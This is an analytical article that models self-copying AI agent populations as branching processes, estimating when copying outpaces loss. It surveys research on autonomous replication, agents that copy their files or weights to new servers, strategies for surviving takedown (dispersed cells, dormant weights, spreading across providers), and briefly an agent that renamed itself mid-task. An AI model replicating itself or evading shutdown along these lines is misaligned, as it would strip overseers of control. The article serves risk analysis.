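# Branching-process models of self-copying AI populations whose instances often fail

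## Instances, copies and fatal failures

A self-copying AI population is a set of running AI systems that can start further systems of the same kind. The central question is whether it can last when most of its members fail. In theory, it can last even if nine in ten instances fail before copying themselves, provided the remaining tenth make enough copies. A species of fish similarly lasts although nearly all its young die before they spawn. Whether any real AI population would last is harder to say, partly because people count such systems in incompatible ways, so one observer of a cluster of machines could report one AI while another reports eighteen.

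### Why software copies and people do not

A current AI system is built around a model, a large program that turns inputs such as text into outputs. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how strongly the nodes of its neural network act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term AI agent for a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or handing tasks to other agents. Besides the weights, an agent needs software that lets the model act, a computer to run on and usually some record of what it has done so far. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and closed if the developer keeps them on its own servers, in which case an agent can use the model only by sending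 requests over the network.

Everything in that list except the computer is data, which computers can copy exactly. Nobody can copy a person's memories and skills from one brain to another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about liability for what AI agents do, points out that whoever copies an AI can also choose what to copy: the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the agent's entire conversation so far.

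*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay on agents that run on the open-source framework OpenClaw, estimates that the files that make one such agent distinctive take up about 50 kilobytes. They are this small because the agent relies on a model that runs elsewhere. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, twenty million times as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the agent's files would upload in a fraction of a second and the weights in about nine days.

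In the essay's harmless example, a user called Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a commercial hosting service. BobClaw sets up a server on her account, installs OpenClaw there, copies its own files across and starts the new agent. Two BobClaws with the same personality are then running, although BobClaw did not move any model weights.

### What counts as a member

Whether that makes one AI or two depends on the purpose of the count. *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that there are many coherent places to draw the boundary of a single AI, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites a list of six: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the model together with the software around it. Arbel and colleagues need a unit that the law can usefully punish, so they group AI entities by shared goals, and a thousand instances pursuing one goal might be a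 single agent in law. Grouping by goals doesn't help predict whether a population will die out, because two BobClaws with identical goals can fail on different days, and when one fails the other can keep copying itself.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a much more suitable definition. They define a unit, or one member of a population, as an active AI system, complete with model, tools, memory and computing resources, that can contribute to later attempts to add more such systems. They do not count machines, processes or API calls (single requests to a model over the network). A busy agent may send thousands of requests a day but is still one unit. Part of their reasoning comes from studies of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which already distinguish machines that an attacker has compromised from those that have joined the network.

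An *instance* is one running AI system that can help to start others. A *copy*, or birth, is a new instance that runs and can itself make copies. Crawley and Tanaka also count an addition when a population recruits an AI system that was already running, so a new member need not be a duplicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more narrowly, as an agent's deployment of a complete working replica of itself, including weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. BobClaw does not meet that definition, because the weights stayed where they were. The second BobClaw still counts as a birth in the population if it can do what the first one did.

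A headline failure rate combines two kinds of failure. A *harmless failure* is a copying attempt that produces no copy but leaves the instance able to try again, as when the hosting service is full and BobClaw has to wait until tomorrow. A *fatal failure*, or death, is an event after which the instance never acts again. Crawley and Tanaka's examples of losses are agents that exhaust their compute budgets, lose access to resources, or face detection or shutdown. An ordinary software error can also be fatal. Death can occur outside a copying attempt too, for example when an idle instance runs out of money.

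An agent that fails at 99 of every 100 copying attempts will probably succeed eventually if all its failures are harmless, having lost only time and money. If all the failures are fatal, 99 in 100 such agents are destroyed on their first attempt. A test that records only successes would give both kinds of agent the same score of 1%.

Death is also hard to observe, because it means that an instance will never run again. An instance that has been silent for a week may have lost its server permanently, or it may resume once someone pays a bill. Anyone who estimates death rates has to choose how long an instance must be silent before it counts as dead, and a short cut-off will include some instances that are only dormant.

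The *founders* are the one or more instances with which a population starts. *Persistence* means that at least one of their descendants is still running after a stated time. The time must be stated because a population that lasts a week may not last a year. A single faltering descendant at that time is enough for persistence, whereas an earlier peak of ten thousand instances does not count if all of them have since stopped.

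### Hard cases

Suppose an agent's server reboots overnight and the agent starts again in the morning with its memory intact. Crawley and Tanaka would record no change, because moving or restarting a system adds to the population only if it results in an additional active system. The instance hasn't died either, since it acted again. An observer who logged the night as a death followed by a birth would get the right population size but overestimate the birth and death rates and greatly underestimate lifetimes. If the old version is still running somewhere when the restored one starts, however, there are two instances.

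Arbel and colleagues also worry about an agent that changes piece by piece, through updated weights, revised instructions and new context, until little of the original remains. This is a puzzle for a court, but it hardly matters for a headcount because one system was running throughout.

Subagents are harder to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent in 2030 that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and they ask whether this is one agent or eighteen. Crawley and Tanaka treat a controller and its subagents as a single unit if the whole group behaves like one system, which leaves room for judgement. A natural way to apply this rule is to ask what would happen if the controller were removed. The group is one instance if all seventeen copies would stop, and more than one if any of them could carry on and start further systems. How the group is counted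 can matter more than every other source of error. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, and a careless count of a system like that could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

A copy that runs but cannot make copies does not count as a birth unless it can at least help other instances to copy. Such help is enough for Crawley and Tanaka because they study agents that collaborate. The copy may be unable to reproduce because its parent could pay for only one server and left it no money, or because it runs on a weaker model that is not capable enough. It can still send spam or run up bills, so it matters to whoever has to clean up after it. A copy that is able to make copies but dies before its first attempt counts as a member of the population with no offspring. The nine in ten in the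 opening question are members of this kind.

A model can count sterile copies as members if it also records them as having no offspring. Suppose each fertile instance starts ten copies, five of them sterile. If only fertile copies count, each fertile instance has five offspring. If all copies count, half the members have ten offspring and half have none, so the average is still five. Using ten as the average would be wrong because it ignores the half that have no offspring.

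### Weights on a shelf

Weights stored on a disk or a public download site are not an instance. They make no copying attempts and suffer no fatal failures until someone, or some running agent, loads them onto suitable hardware and adds the software that lets them act. But stored weights change what extinction means. In the simplest mathematical models, a population that reaches zero stays there, or "extinction is forever" in the words of *Branching Processes* (2007), an online introduction to the subject. An AI population with no running instances may restart from stored weights.

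Bengio and colleagues stress that developers cannot recall open weights. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already stored the files still has them. So even if every instance running on an open-weight model is shut down, an unknown number of people still have the main thing needed to restart one. Closed weights are also dormant, but developers restrict access to them, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The dormant part of an agent like BobClaw is even smaller, consisting of a few text files that anyone with access to a capable model could use.

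Ordinary malware offers a rough precedent. *Personality Self-Replicators* recounts that in 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized the servers behind a program called Emotet and made arrests. Within a year Emotet was spreading again. This suggests only that a large takedown may not be final. The people behind malware may want to revive it, and a set of weights stays dormant until somebody decides to run it.

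A revival is simplest to model as a new population with a new founder. The mathematics of a single population then applies unchanged. How often people start new populations is a separate question, which depends more on human behaviour than on software.

### One task, one copy, a lasting population

Discussions of AI replication often conflate three claims that need very different evidence: that an agent can complete a task, that it can make one copy of itself, and that a population of copies can sustain itself. An agent that can rent a server can complete one task that copying may require, but it will produce no copy if it fails at any other necessary step. Showing that an agent can copy itself requires a run in which every step works and a check that the new instance could do the same. Agents have already copied themselves in controlled tests, including those in *Language Models Can Autonomously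 Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade.

Whether a population can sustain itself depends on the rates at which instances are added and lost, so a count of successful copies cannot establish it without a count of losses. Crawley and Tanaka state explicitly that additions must outpace losses for a population to grow. The Palisade paper is less careful in one passage, which goes straight from an agent that has escaped its original infrastructure and begun to replicate to "a growing, physically distributed population". That could happen, but the same beginning could also lead to three instances that all run out of money within days.

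*Personality Self-Replicators* proposes separate tests for whether an agent can get itself running on a new host, whether it can stay active there for, say, a week, and whether it can make additional copies beyond the first and tends to do so. An agent might pass any one of these tests and fail the others. A population can last even if many of its agents make no copies, because a few that make many can compensate.

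### What a branching process is

A branching process is a mathematical model of a population in which each member of every generation leaves a random number of offspring. Francis Galton introduced the simplest version to study how long family names survive when only sons pass them on, and the mathematician Watson solved it almost at once.

In a simple model, each instance independently has a 90% chance of dying without making a copy and a 10% chance of making twelve copies before it dies. A population that starts with one instance therefore has a 90% chance of ending with that instance. If the founder does make twelve copies, the chance that all twelve die without copying themselves is about 28%. Later generations can fail in the same way, so even a population that outlasts its founder eventually dies out about two times in three. Overall, a population with a single founder has a 3% to 4%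 chance of lasting indefinitely. If successful instances made five copies instead of twelve, ten instances would leave only five copies on average, and the population would be certain to die out eventually.

The simplest model assumes that instances are identical and independent. Every instance, in every generation, draws its number of copies from the same probability distribution, and the number one instance draws doesn't affect the number another draws. Under these assumptions, each copy starts a process that follows the same probabilities as its founder's, and the population's future depends on its past only through the number of instances running now.

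The assumption that members are identical is more plausible for software than for families, because software is copied exactly, at least until agents start to edit their own files. The assumption that members are independent is less plausible, because instances that run the same model have the same flaws, and thousands of them may rely on one company's servers. Collaboration also breaks independence. In Crawley and Tanaka's own model, an attempt to add members becomes more likely to succeed as more agents join in.

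## The argument that a population can outlast its members

In rogue replication, AI agents copy and sustain themselves without human authorisation or control. People usually worry about it because shutting down one instance achieves little if it has already made copies, since someone must find those too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes the result as a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task, with no party able to enforce a shutdown. Its few precautions include caps on the number of agents and on their total spending.

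### A threshold for single agents

Early work on the subject barely addresses whether such a population would survive. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues left out the ability to escape from a developer's servers because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the weights.

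Kinniment and colleagues pointed to population size to explain why self-copying matters. They argued that if a system can spread outside human control, anyone assessing its risks has to ask what it could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies might spend their money on more copies or on training better successors, and even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale. The paper gives no estimate of how long a copy would last, but its purpose didn't require one, because a system that can't copy itself won't form a population, whatever the death rate.

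The agents tested in 2023 fell well short of the threshold. Researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them twelve tasks, including installing an open model on a rented server and writing a script to restart the agent whenever its machine rebooted. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the researchers thought even the hardest task was easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They also warned that their tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

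### Could anyone shut them all down?

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Segerie (2024) argued that people discussed the threat of autonomous replication too little and that the world was approaching a point of no return. He wanted a nonproliferation treaty. If renting a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models) costs $1 an hour, an agent must earn $1 an hour, continuously and without help, to keep running. If it can, its numbers may grow exponentially for a while and then level off, leaving something like an endemic virus. Segerie thought that eradicating it would cost too much, because people could relaunch models they had downloaded, agents could lie dormant on private computers, and a single survivor could start the spread again.

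He made this claim about agents that can adapt well enough to resist shutdown, and gave a 60% chance that they would lead to a gradual loss of control. He expected that people could stop earlier, clumsier agents if they caused enough trouble.

Several commenters disagreed. One critic argued that rogue agents would live on the fringes of society, constantly evading people's efforts to find them, and that any group rich enough to matter would also have to fool the police. Larger groups would be easier to detect. The critic conceded that it is hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it fairly easy to stop them from spending it on computing power.

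The most careful defence of Segerie's side claimed only that roughly human-level agents would be hard to eliminate completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Its author accepted that governments could limit the scale of rogue agents and shut them out of most of the supply of AI chips. But if the agents worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own operations and security, finding one cell would give little help in finding the next. Insurgent groups and hacker networks organised this way have survived heavy pressure. The comparison is imperfect because an agent on a rented server has to keep paying for it or stop running, while an insurgent can go home and wait for a year.

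The death rate of a rogue population depends on how hard people try to hunt it down as well as on what is technically possible, and that effort is also uncertain. One participant in the exchange put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60%.

### Spawning against takedown

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expresses this dispute as an inequality. It defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can pay for and maintain its own operation without human involvement, and it describes four levels of progress toward one.

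A Level 1 agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and money, so revoking its credentials ends it.

A Level 2 agent supports itself, meaning that its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its costs, which include model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still runs on one host, so shutting down that host stops the agent, however much money it has.

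At Level 3 the agent treats any single running environment as disposable. It can set up new instances elsewhere, pass on its memory and keys, and resume work without human help. What persists is then the lineage, meaning the founder and all its descendants, while any particular instance may come and go. Qu and colleagues give the condition for this as

spawn rate > takedown rate.

Level 4 adds the ability to revise strategies, tools and code, so the lineage can continue when platforms change their rules or a source of income ends.

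The conditions for Levels 2 and 3 are closely connected because the spawn rate depends on how much an agent earns beyond its costs. An agent that exactly breaks even can pay its rent indefinitely but can never afford a copy. Qu and colleagues mention one agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts and, separately, a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 a week left. If setting up a copy cost $320, the agent could make one every ten weeks, and its lineage would tend to shrink unless instances lasted more than ten weeks on average.

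The inequality should require spawning to outpace deaths from every cause, not only takedowns. Even if it does, a lineage can die out by chance, although Qu and colleagues write as if it persists once the condition holds. In the earlier example, instances averaged 1.2 copies each, yet a single founder's line died out at least 96 times in 100.

### Agents that copy only their files

The agents in *Personality Self-Replicators*, such as BobClaw, can copy themselves very cheaply because they use a model that runs elsewhere. A commenter on the essay argued that they would therefore have many offspring and invest little in each. By the commenter's estimate, a parent with one ether (a unit of cryptocurrency) could buy about 500 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If the parent gave all its money to one child, a single theft could ruin that child. It could instead start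 a hundred children with enough for 5 million tokens each. If a scammer then emptied one child's wallet, the other 99 could carry on, provided that the same trick did not work on them.

That proviso is hard to meet. The hundred children would have nearly identical files and run on the same model, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool many of the others.

The essay lists several ways to shut such agents down. Hosting services can remove their servers, model providers can refuse their requests, financial companies can cut off their funds, and security researchers can find flaws in the software they run on. In reply to a more alarmed reader, the author emphasized the model providers. Open-weight models were then too poor at long tasks to run a capable replicator, so these agents would depend on the few companies that sold access to better models. The author called this "a very powerful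 point of intervention" and put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%, but agreed that shutdown would become much harder once a sufficiently diverse population existed.

Two months later, the agents in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* made copies that ran open weights on their own machines, so no model provider could have cut them off. But each copy needed a server with suitable GPUs and room for as much as 119 gigabytes of weights. That leaves such agents far fewer servers to run on than an agent like BobClaw, which can use almost any server but needs the continued service of a model company. The essay's author expects the two kinds of agent to merge as models improve.

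### The five premises

Put together, these writers' reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Instances can make working copies of themselves.
2. They make copies faster than instances die.
3. Failures are largely independent, so one cause rarely kills many instances.
4. Machines to run on, and money to pay for them, do not run out.
5. Descendants keep the ability to copy.

If all five assumptions are true, a population that gets through its risky early generations will probably last, even if most of its members fail. None of these writers states all five, but Crawley and Tanaka are the most explicit. They assume that the population loses a constant fraction of its members in each period and that computing power, credentials and recruitable systems never become scarce.

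It is well established that agents can copy themselves in tests, but much less so that they could do it repeatedly in the wild. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably complete key steps in replication, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud servers, and that persistence had been shown only in certain laboratory settings. In May, the Palisade paper reported complete copies, but its targets were deliberately easy and lacked the defences of real systems. The researchers reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows once an agent has access to a machine, and that agents are separately getting better at gaining access.

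The Palisade researchers compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy takes with the 10 days that a typical company takes to detect an intrusion. This comparison includes only one cause of death and leaves out the time that agents spend on failed attempts. If taken literally, it also implies that a population doubling every hour would reach about 10⁷² instances in ten days, so something other than detection would have to stop the growth long before then. Detection may also speed up as a population grows, as Segerie's critic expected. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting the loss rate vary with population size as a natural extension of their model.

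Instances of one lineage may not fail independently, because they may share a bank balance as well as a model and a supplier. Qu and colleagues describe copies that all draw on one wallet set up by their developer, who could cut off the whole population's funds by withdrawing the money. They expect wholly or partly shared wallets to appear early, because these let developers profit from the copies. The first such populations might therefore have the off switch that the Palisade paper warns would be missing. The authors respond that copies can spread across providers and countries, and that a copy with its own working funds would not depend on the shared wallet. That would protect it if a provider shut it out or the developer withdrew the money, but not from a flaw in the model that every copy runs.

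The population would need enough machines and money to keep copying itself. The Palisade researchers say the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines it can reach, since few servers on the open internet have the necessary GPUs. They expect this to ease as models shrink and GPUs become more common. A commenter on Segerie's post pointed out that ordinary companies would also run agents that set up more agents, and that competition among them would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the computing power. A rogue agent would then have no surplus to spend on copies.

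Qu and colleagues respond to doubts about income by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in a few niches, or only some of the time. They expect the range of profitable work to widen as models become more efficient and servers get cheaper. But better and cheaper agents would not remove the problem of competition, because if every company can run an agent that does the work well, a rogue agent will find it harder to charge much for the same work.

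A population can outlast its members only if enough descendants can still copy themselves. An agent that edits its own files can break something it used to do well, and Qu and colleagues count reliable self-modification among the unsolved problems. They propose that the agent test each change before adopting it and undo changes that make things worse. Copies that do not edit themselves may struggle too. In the Palisade paper, success fell from 19% at the first link of a chain to 6% at the third, although the targets changed at each link, which may account for some or all of the drop. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects these agents to evolve but also points out that plenty of evolutionary lineages go extinct.

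The five premises leave open why an instance would start copying itself. According to the Palisade paper, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that no model it tested had tried to replicate itself unprompted, although the models' measured ability to do so rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. However, a person could tell an agent to replicate, and *Personality Self-Replicators* treats it as mostly unimportant whether a lineage began with a deliberate instruction, a careless one or an odd response to an ordinary one. The lineage's survival depends on whether its copies keep trying to replicate, because even a capable copy will have no offspring if it stops to ask a human for permission and never gets it.

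### A scenario that assumes survival

*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the better-known forecast *AI 2027*, describes what might happen if all five premises held. In the story, people begin releasing self-copying agents in mid-2026, some carelessly and others on purpose, often with starting funds in cryptocurrency. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026 and about a million by April 2027. Governments cannot eliminate them without closing most data centres, so they target the most harmful ones first.

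The scenario is useful for thinking through consequences but is not evidence that such a population would survive. Its agents are impossible to eradicate because there are so many of them, and they become numerous only because governments respond slowly while there are few. A faster response, or early bad luck for the agents, would change the outcome. Real events have also fallen behind the scenario's timetable. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka still described such populations as something that may emerge.

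### Surviving, growing and doing harm

A population could persist for years without becoming large, and it could become large without doing much damage. People who agree about whether a population would survive often disagree about how large it would become and how much damage it would do.

Even those who expect rogue agents to survive tend to expect limits on their population. The commenter who thought complete elimination would be difficult declined to claim that rogue agents could obtain 5% of the world's GPUs, and expected their position to worsen as governments took more care over new chips. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* puts the number of its human-level agents at a few million at most, because each needs so much hardware. Segerie's comparison with an endemic virus also implies that the population would level off.

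A population finds it harder to stay hidden as it grows. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that an agent which harms nobody and uses few resources looks much like any other small web application. Such an agent could last a long time because nobody has a reason to look for it. Once its descendants commit fraud on a large scale or buy up computing power, banks, hosting companies and the police have a reason to look and more traces to follow. The activities that would make a population dangerous may therefore also raise its death rate.

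Segerie's critic was willing to worry about rogue superintelligences but thought less capable rogue AIs were an overrated threat. To remain relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. The critic worried much more about the millions of other AI systems that people would be giving sensitive work, some of which might be pursuing the wrong goals from inside important institutions. *Personality Self-Replicators* similarly plays down the threat, comparing its agents to computer viruses, which waste time and money and damage trust but don't threaten civilisation. One of its commenters guessed that people would be happy to trade with most self-copying agents, since honest business is a much larger part of the economy than crime.

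Qu and colleagues answer that even a few such agents could matter a great deal, as early malware, botnets and blockchains did after starting on the fringe. These precedents are a biased sample, because they leave out fringe software that came to nothing. In the exchange over Segerie's post, a commenter raised a more specific worry. If AI development began to look too dangerous, governments might try to slow it down, but powerful agents that no one controlled could carry on regardless. The commenter suggested that their presence might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

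## When copying outpaces loss

Copying outpaces loss, and the expected population of self-copying agents grows, when each instance makes on average more than one copy before it dies. An agent that succeeds at only 5% of its copying attempts may exceed this threshold while one that succeeds at 45% falls below it, because the outcome also depends on how many of the failures are fatal.

### Counting by generations

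Let p₀ be the chance that an instance makes no copies in its lifetime, p₁ the chance that it makes exactly one, and pₖ the chance that it makes exactly k. The mean offspring number, m, is the average number of copies, weighted by these chances:

m = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

In the earlier example, nine in ten instances made no copies and one in ten made twelve, so m was 0.1 × 12 = 1.2.

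If one generation has 50 instances, the next has 50 × m on average, and the one after that has 50 × m × m. Each generation multiplies the expected size by m, so for a population with N₀ founders,

expected size of generation n = N₀ × mⁿ.

A hundred founders with m = 1.2 would have an average of about 619 descendants in the tenth generation. With m = 0.5 the average would be about 0.1, so at least nine in ten such populations would have died out by then. In *Stochastic individual-based models*, lecture notes on the mathematics of evolution, Bovier and Kraut (2026) call a process subcritical if m is below 1, critical if it is 1 and supercritical if it is above 1.

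### Counting by the clock

Real instances would not copy themselves in step. One that started on Monday might still be making copies on Friday, alongside its own great-grandchildren, so it is often easier to work with rates. Let λ be the average number of copies that an instance makes per unit of time, and μ its death rate. Over a very short time dt, a population of N instances gains λN dt members and loses μN dt on average. It therefore changes at a rate of (λ − μ)N, and a quantity that changes in proportion to its own size follows an exponential curve:

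expected size at time t = N₀ × e^((λ − μ)t).

The average grows if λ is larger than μ and stays constant if they are equal. If μ is larger, it falls exponentially and, as *A First Look at First-Passage Processes* (2022) puts it, "quickly goes to zero".

Both methods give the same threshold. Instances with a constant death rate μ live for 1/μ on average and make λ copies per unit of time, so m = λ/μ, and m is above 1 exactly when λ − μ is above zero. With λ = 0.05 and μ = 0.04 per hour, an average instance lives for 25 hours and makes 1.25 copies. The population grows by about 1% an hour and doubles in 69 hours.

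Published values of m are not always comparable, because authors count offspring differently. Bovier and Kraut describe the same process as one in which each individual ends by leaving either nothing or two successors, as a dividing bacterium does. An instance that copies itself and keeps running then counts as one of its own two successors. With the rates above, this method gives an average of about 1.11 instead of 1.25. Both averages exceed 1 only when λ exceeds μ.

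### One attempt at a time

Anyone testing an agent is more likely to see single copying attempts than whole lifetimes. An attempt succeeds with chance p, fails harmlessly with chance h or kills the instance with chance d, where p + h + d = 1. (This p is different from p₁, the chance that an instance makes exactly one copy in its whole life.) Suppose for now that these chances never change and that instances die only while trying to copy.

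After a success, the instance has made one copy and is otherwise back where it started, with another m copies to come on average. After a harmless failure it is back where it started with nothing gained, and after a fatal failure it makes no more copies. So

m = p(1 + m) + hm.

Collecting the terms in m gives m(1 − p − h) = p, and since 1 − p − h is just d,

m = p/d.

Counting attempts gives the same answer. An instance makes 1/d attempts on average, including the one that kills it, and each attempt yields p copies on average.

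The population therefore grows on average if p is greater than d, meaning that an attempt is more likely to produce a copy than to kill the instance. The chance of a harmless failure does not affect this condition.

An agent with p = 0.05, h = 0.91 and d = 0.04 fails at 95% of its attempts. But an instance makes an average of 25 attempts before it dies, which yield an average of 1.25 copies, so the population grows. At one attempt an hour, the rates match those in the previous example, and the population doubles about every three days.

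Harmless failures do slow growth. An agent with p = 0.5, h = 0.1 and d = 0.4 also has an m of 1.25, but its population would double in about 7 hours instead of 70. With p = 0.005 and d = 0.004, m would still be 1.25, but more than 99% of attempts would be harmless failures and doubling would take about four weeks.

Conversely, a fairly capable agent's population can shrink, for example if p = 0.45, h = 0.05 and d = 0.50. This agent is nine times as likely to succeed at each attempt as the 5% agent, but on average it makes only two attempts and leaves 0.9 copies before it dies. Its population shrinks by 5% with each round of attempts, so a hundred founders would be down to about eight instances after 50 rounds. An instance could have daily rates of 0.60 for copying and 0.65 for death, but these could not be the values of p and d, because the chances for a single attempt cannot add up to more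 than 1.

Because the chances add up to 1, an agent that succeeds at more than half of its attempts has a d below one half. It is above the threshold even if all its failures are fatal, as long as nothing else kills it. If it succeeds less than half the time, the success rate alone isn't enough to determine whether it is above the threshold.

A successful attempt may also produce several copies at once. If it produces κ on average, m becomes κp/d. For an agent with p = 0.01 and d = 0.04, m would be 0.25, far below the threshold, if each success made one copy, but 1.25 if each made five. *Consistent estimation in subcritical birth-and-death processes* (2025) gives the equivalent rule for rates, which multiplies the rate of birth events by the average number of members each one adds, then subtracts the death rate.

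Crawley and Tanaka reach the same condition for agents that do not collaborate, except that they count losses from all causes over a fixed interval. The chance of success must exceed the fraction of instances lost divided by κ. Population size makes no difference, because doubling the number of instances doubles both the copies made and the instances lost.

### Retries that can kill

People who test AI agents often report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with chance p, all n of them fail with chance (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

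1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) sums up this measure, known as pass@k, with the question "Can retries rescue the task?" For an agent with p = 0.05, it seems they can, since the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

The formula works well where failures do no damage. *AEROS* (2026), a paper on robot-control software, reports 100 trials of a task in which one step failed half the time. The robot completed the task 49% of the time without a retry and 79% with one, close to the 75% the formula gives. It could try again because a failed step left it in working order. If half of the failures had wrecked the robot, one retry would have raised success only to about 63%, and no number of retries could have raised it above 67%.

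Even when an agent survives its failures, retrying can achieve much less than the formula suggests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes tests of coding agents on chains of 20 requests, with eight fresh attempts at each chain. The models completed 39% to 67% of chains per attempt on average, and 60% to 84% at least once in eight attempts. Under the formula, even a 39% chance per attempt would give at least one success on 98% of chains. The formula's figure is too high because the chains differed in difficulty, and no model completed 19 of them in any of its eight attempts. An agent trying to copy itself could similarly face an obstacle that it can't get past, however many times it tries.

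Fatal failures impose a lower ceiling. An instance that has not yet made a copy reaches its second attempt only if the first failed harmlessly, its third only if the first two did, and so on. Its chance of making at least one copy in n attempts is therefore p + hp + h²p + … + hⁿ⁻¹p, which simplifies to

p/(p + d) × (1 − hⁿ).

As n grows, hⁿ shrinks towards zero and the chance levels off at p/(p + d). For the 5% agent that is 0.05/0.09, or about 56%.

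| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one copy if every failure is survivable | Chance if 4% of attempts are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% |
| 20 | 64% | 47% |
| 50 | 92% | 55% |
| 100 | 99% | 56% |
| No limit | 100% | 56% |

So it is misleading to say that such an agent has unlimited retries, even if nobody limits its attempts. About half of all instances are dead by their 17th attempt, and fewer than 2% survive 100. The survivable-retry formula is especially misleading for agents with low success rates, because they need the most attempts and so risk death most often.

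The same ceiling appears in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which studies language models that reason in steps. A model checks each intermediate result before building on it and can try again after a rejection. If later steps can't repair errors, accepting a single wrong result ruins the answer. More retries make the model less likely to run out of attempts, but they don't change the proportion of accepted results that are correct. Raising that proportion takes a better way of generating or checking results. Likewise, a self-copying agent has to improve the ratio of p to d, which it can't do just by trying more often.

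Many real failures are neither clearly harmless nor clearly fatal. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent would not have undone the renaming. They also warn that an agent that retries a payment may pay twice, because the model writes a new request each time and the usual safeguards against duplicates may not recognise it as a repeat. A self-copying agent that paid twice would survive the failure but have less money for its next attempt.

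Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, none of which were attempts at self-copying. They judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In a separate count of 58 failed runs, 26 ended after a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. Such an agent is dead only if nothing restarts it. Anyone estimating h and d has to decide how to classify cases like these, and that choice may change m substantially.

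Even an otherwise harmless failure costs money, which can run out. Suppose that each instance of the 5% agent starts with enough money for 25 attempts, earns nothing and stops for good when the money is gone. The agent's m falls from 1.25 to 0.80, because some instances that would have copied themselves run out of money first. Each instance would have to start with enough money for about 40 attempts for m to reach 1.

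### What raises m and what only changes the speed

Epidemiologists have a similar number for diseases, the average number of people that one case infects. *Sensitivity analysis of the infection transmissibility in the UK*, a paper on COVID-19, calculates it as the chance of infection per contact, times the rate of contacts, times the length of time that a person is infectious. For a self-copying agent the equivalent is

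m = chance that an attempt succeeds × attempts per hour × average lifetime in hours.

The formula suggests that an agent could raise its m by copying more reliably or surviving longer. Attempting copies more often also raises m, but only if something other than copying can kill the instance. If every death happens during an attempt, an agent that tries twice as often survives half as long on average, so m stays at p/d.

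Now suppose that instances also die from other causes, such as a takedown by a hosting company, at a rate of δ per hour. If each instance makes a attempts per hour, then λ = ap and μ = ad + δ, so

m = ap/(ad + δ).

For the 5% agent with δ = 0.02, one attempt an hour gives an m of 0.83, so the population shrinks. Two attempts an hour raise m to exactly 1, and four raise it to 1.11. As copying gets faster, m approaches but never exceeds 1.25, because almost all deaths then come from the copying attempts themselves. Harmless failures matter more than in the simpler model, since each one uses up time in which something else may kill the instance.

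Multiplying the copying rate and the death rate by the same factor changes only how fast the population grows or shrinks. If a faster model let instances copy themselves twice as fast but also made them fail twice as often, a growing population would grow twice as fast and a shrinking one would die out in half the time.

So m alone can't show how quickly a population will grow. As *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains, growth also depends on the generation interval, which for a disease is the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. In the model with constant rates, a population whose instances live for an average time L grows at a rate of (m − 1)/L. If m is 1.25 and instances live for a day on average, the population doubles in about 3 days. If m is 3 but instances live for 30 days on average, it doubles in about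 10 days.

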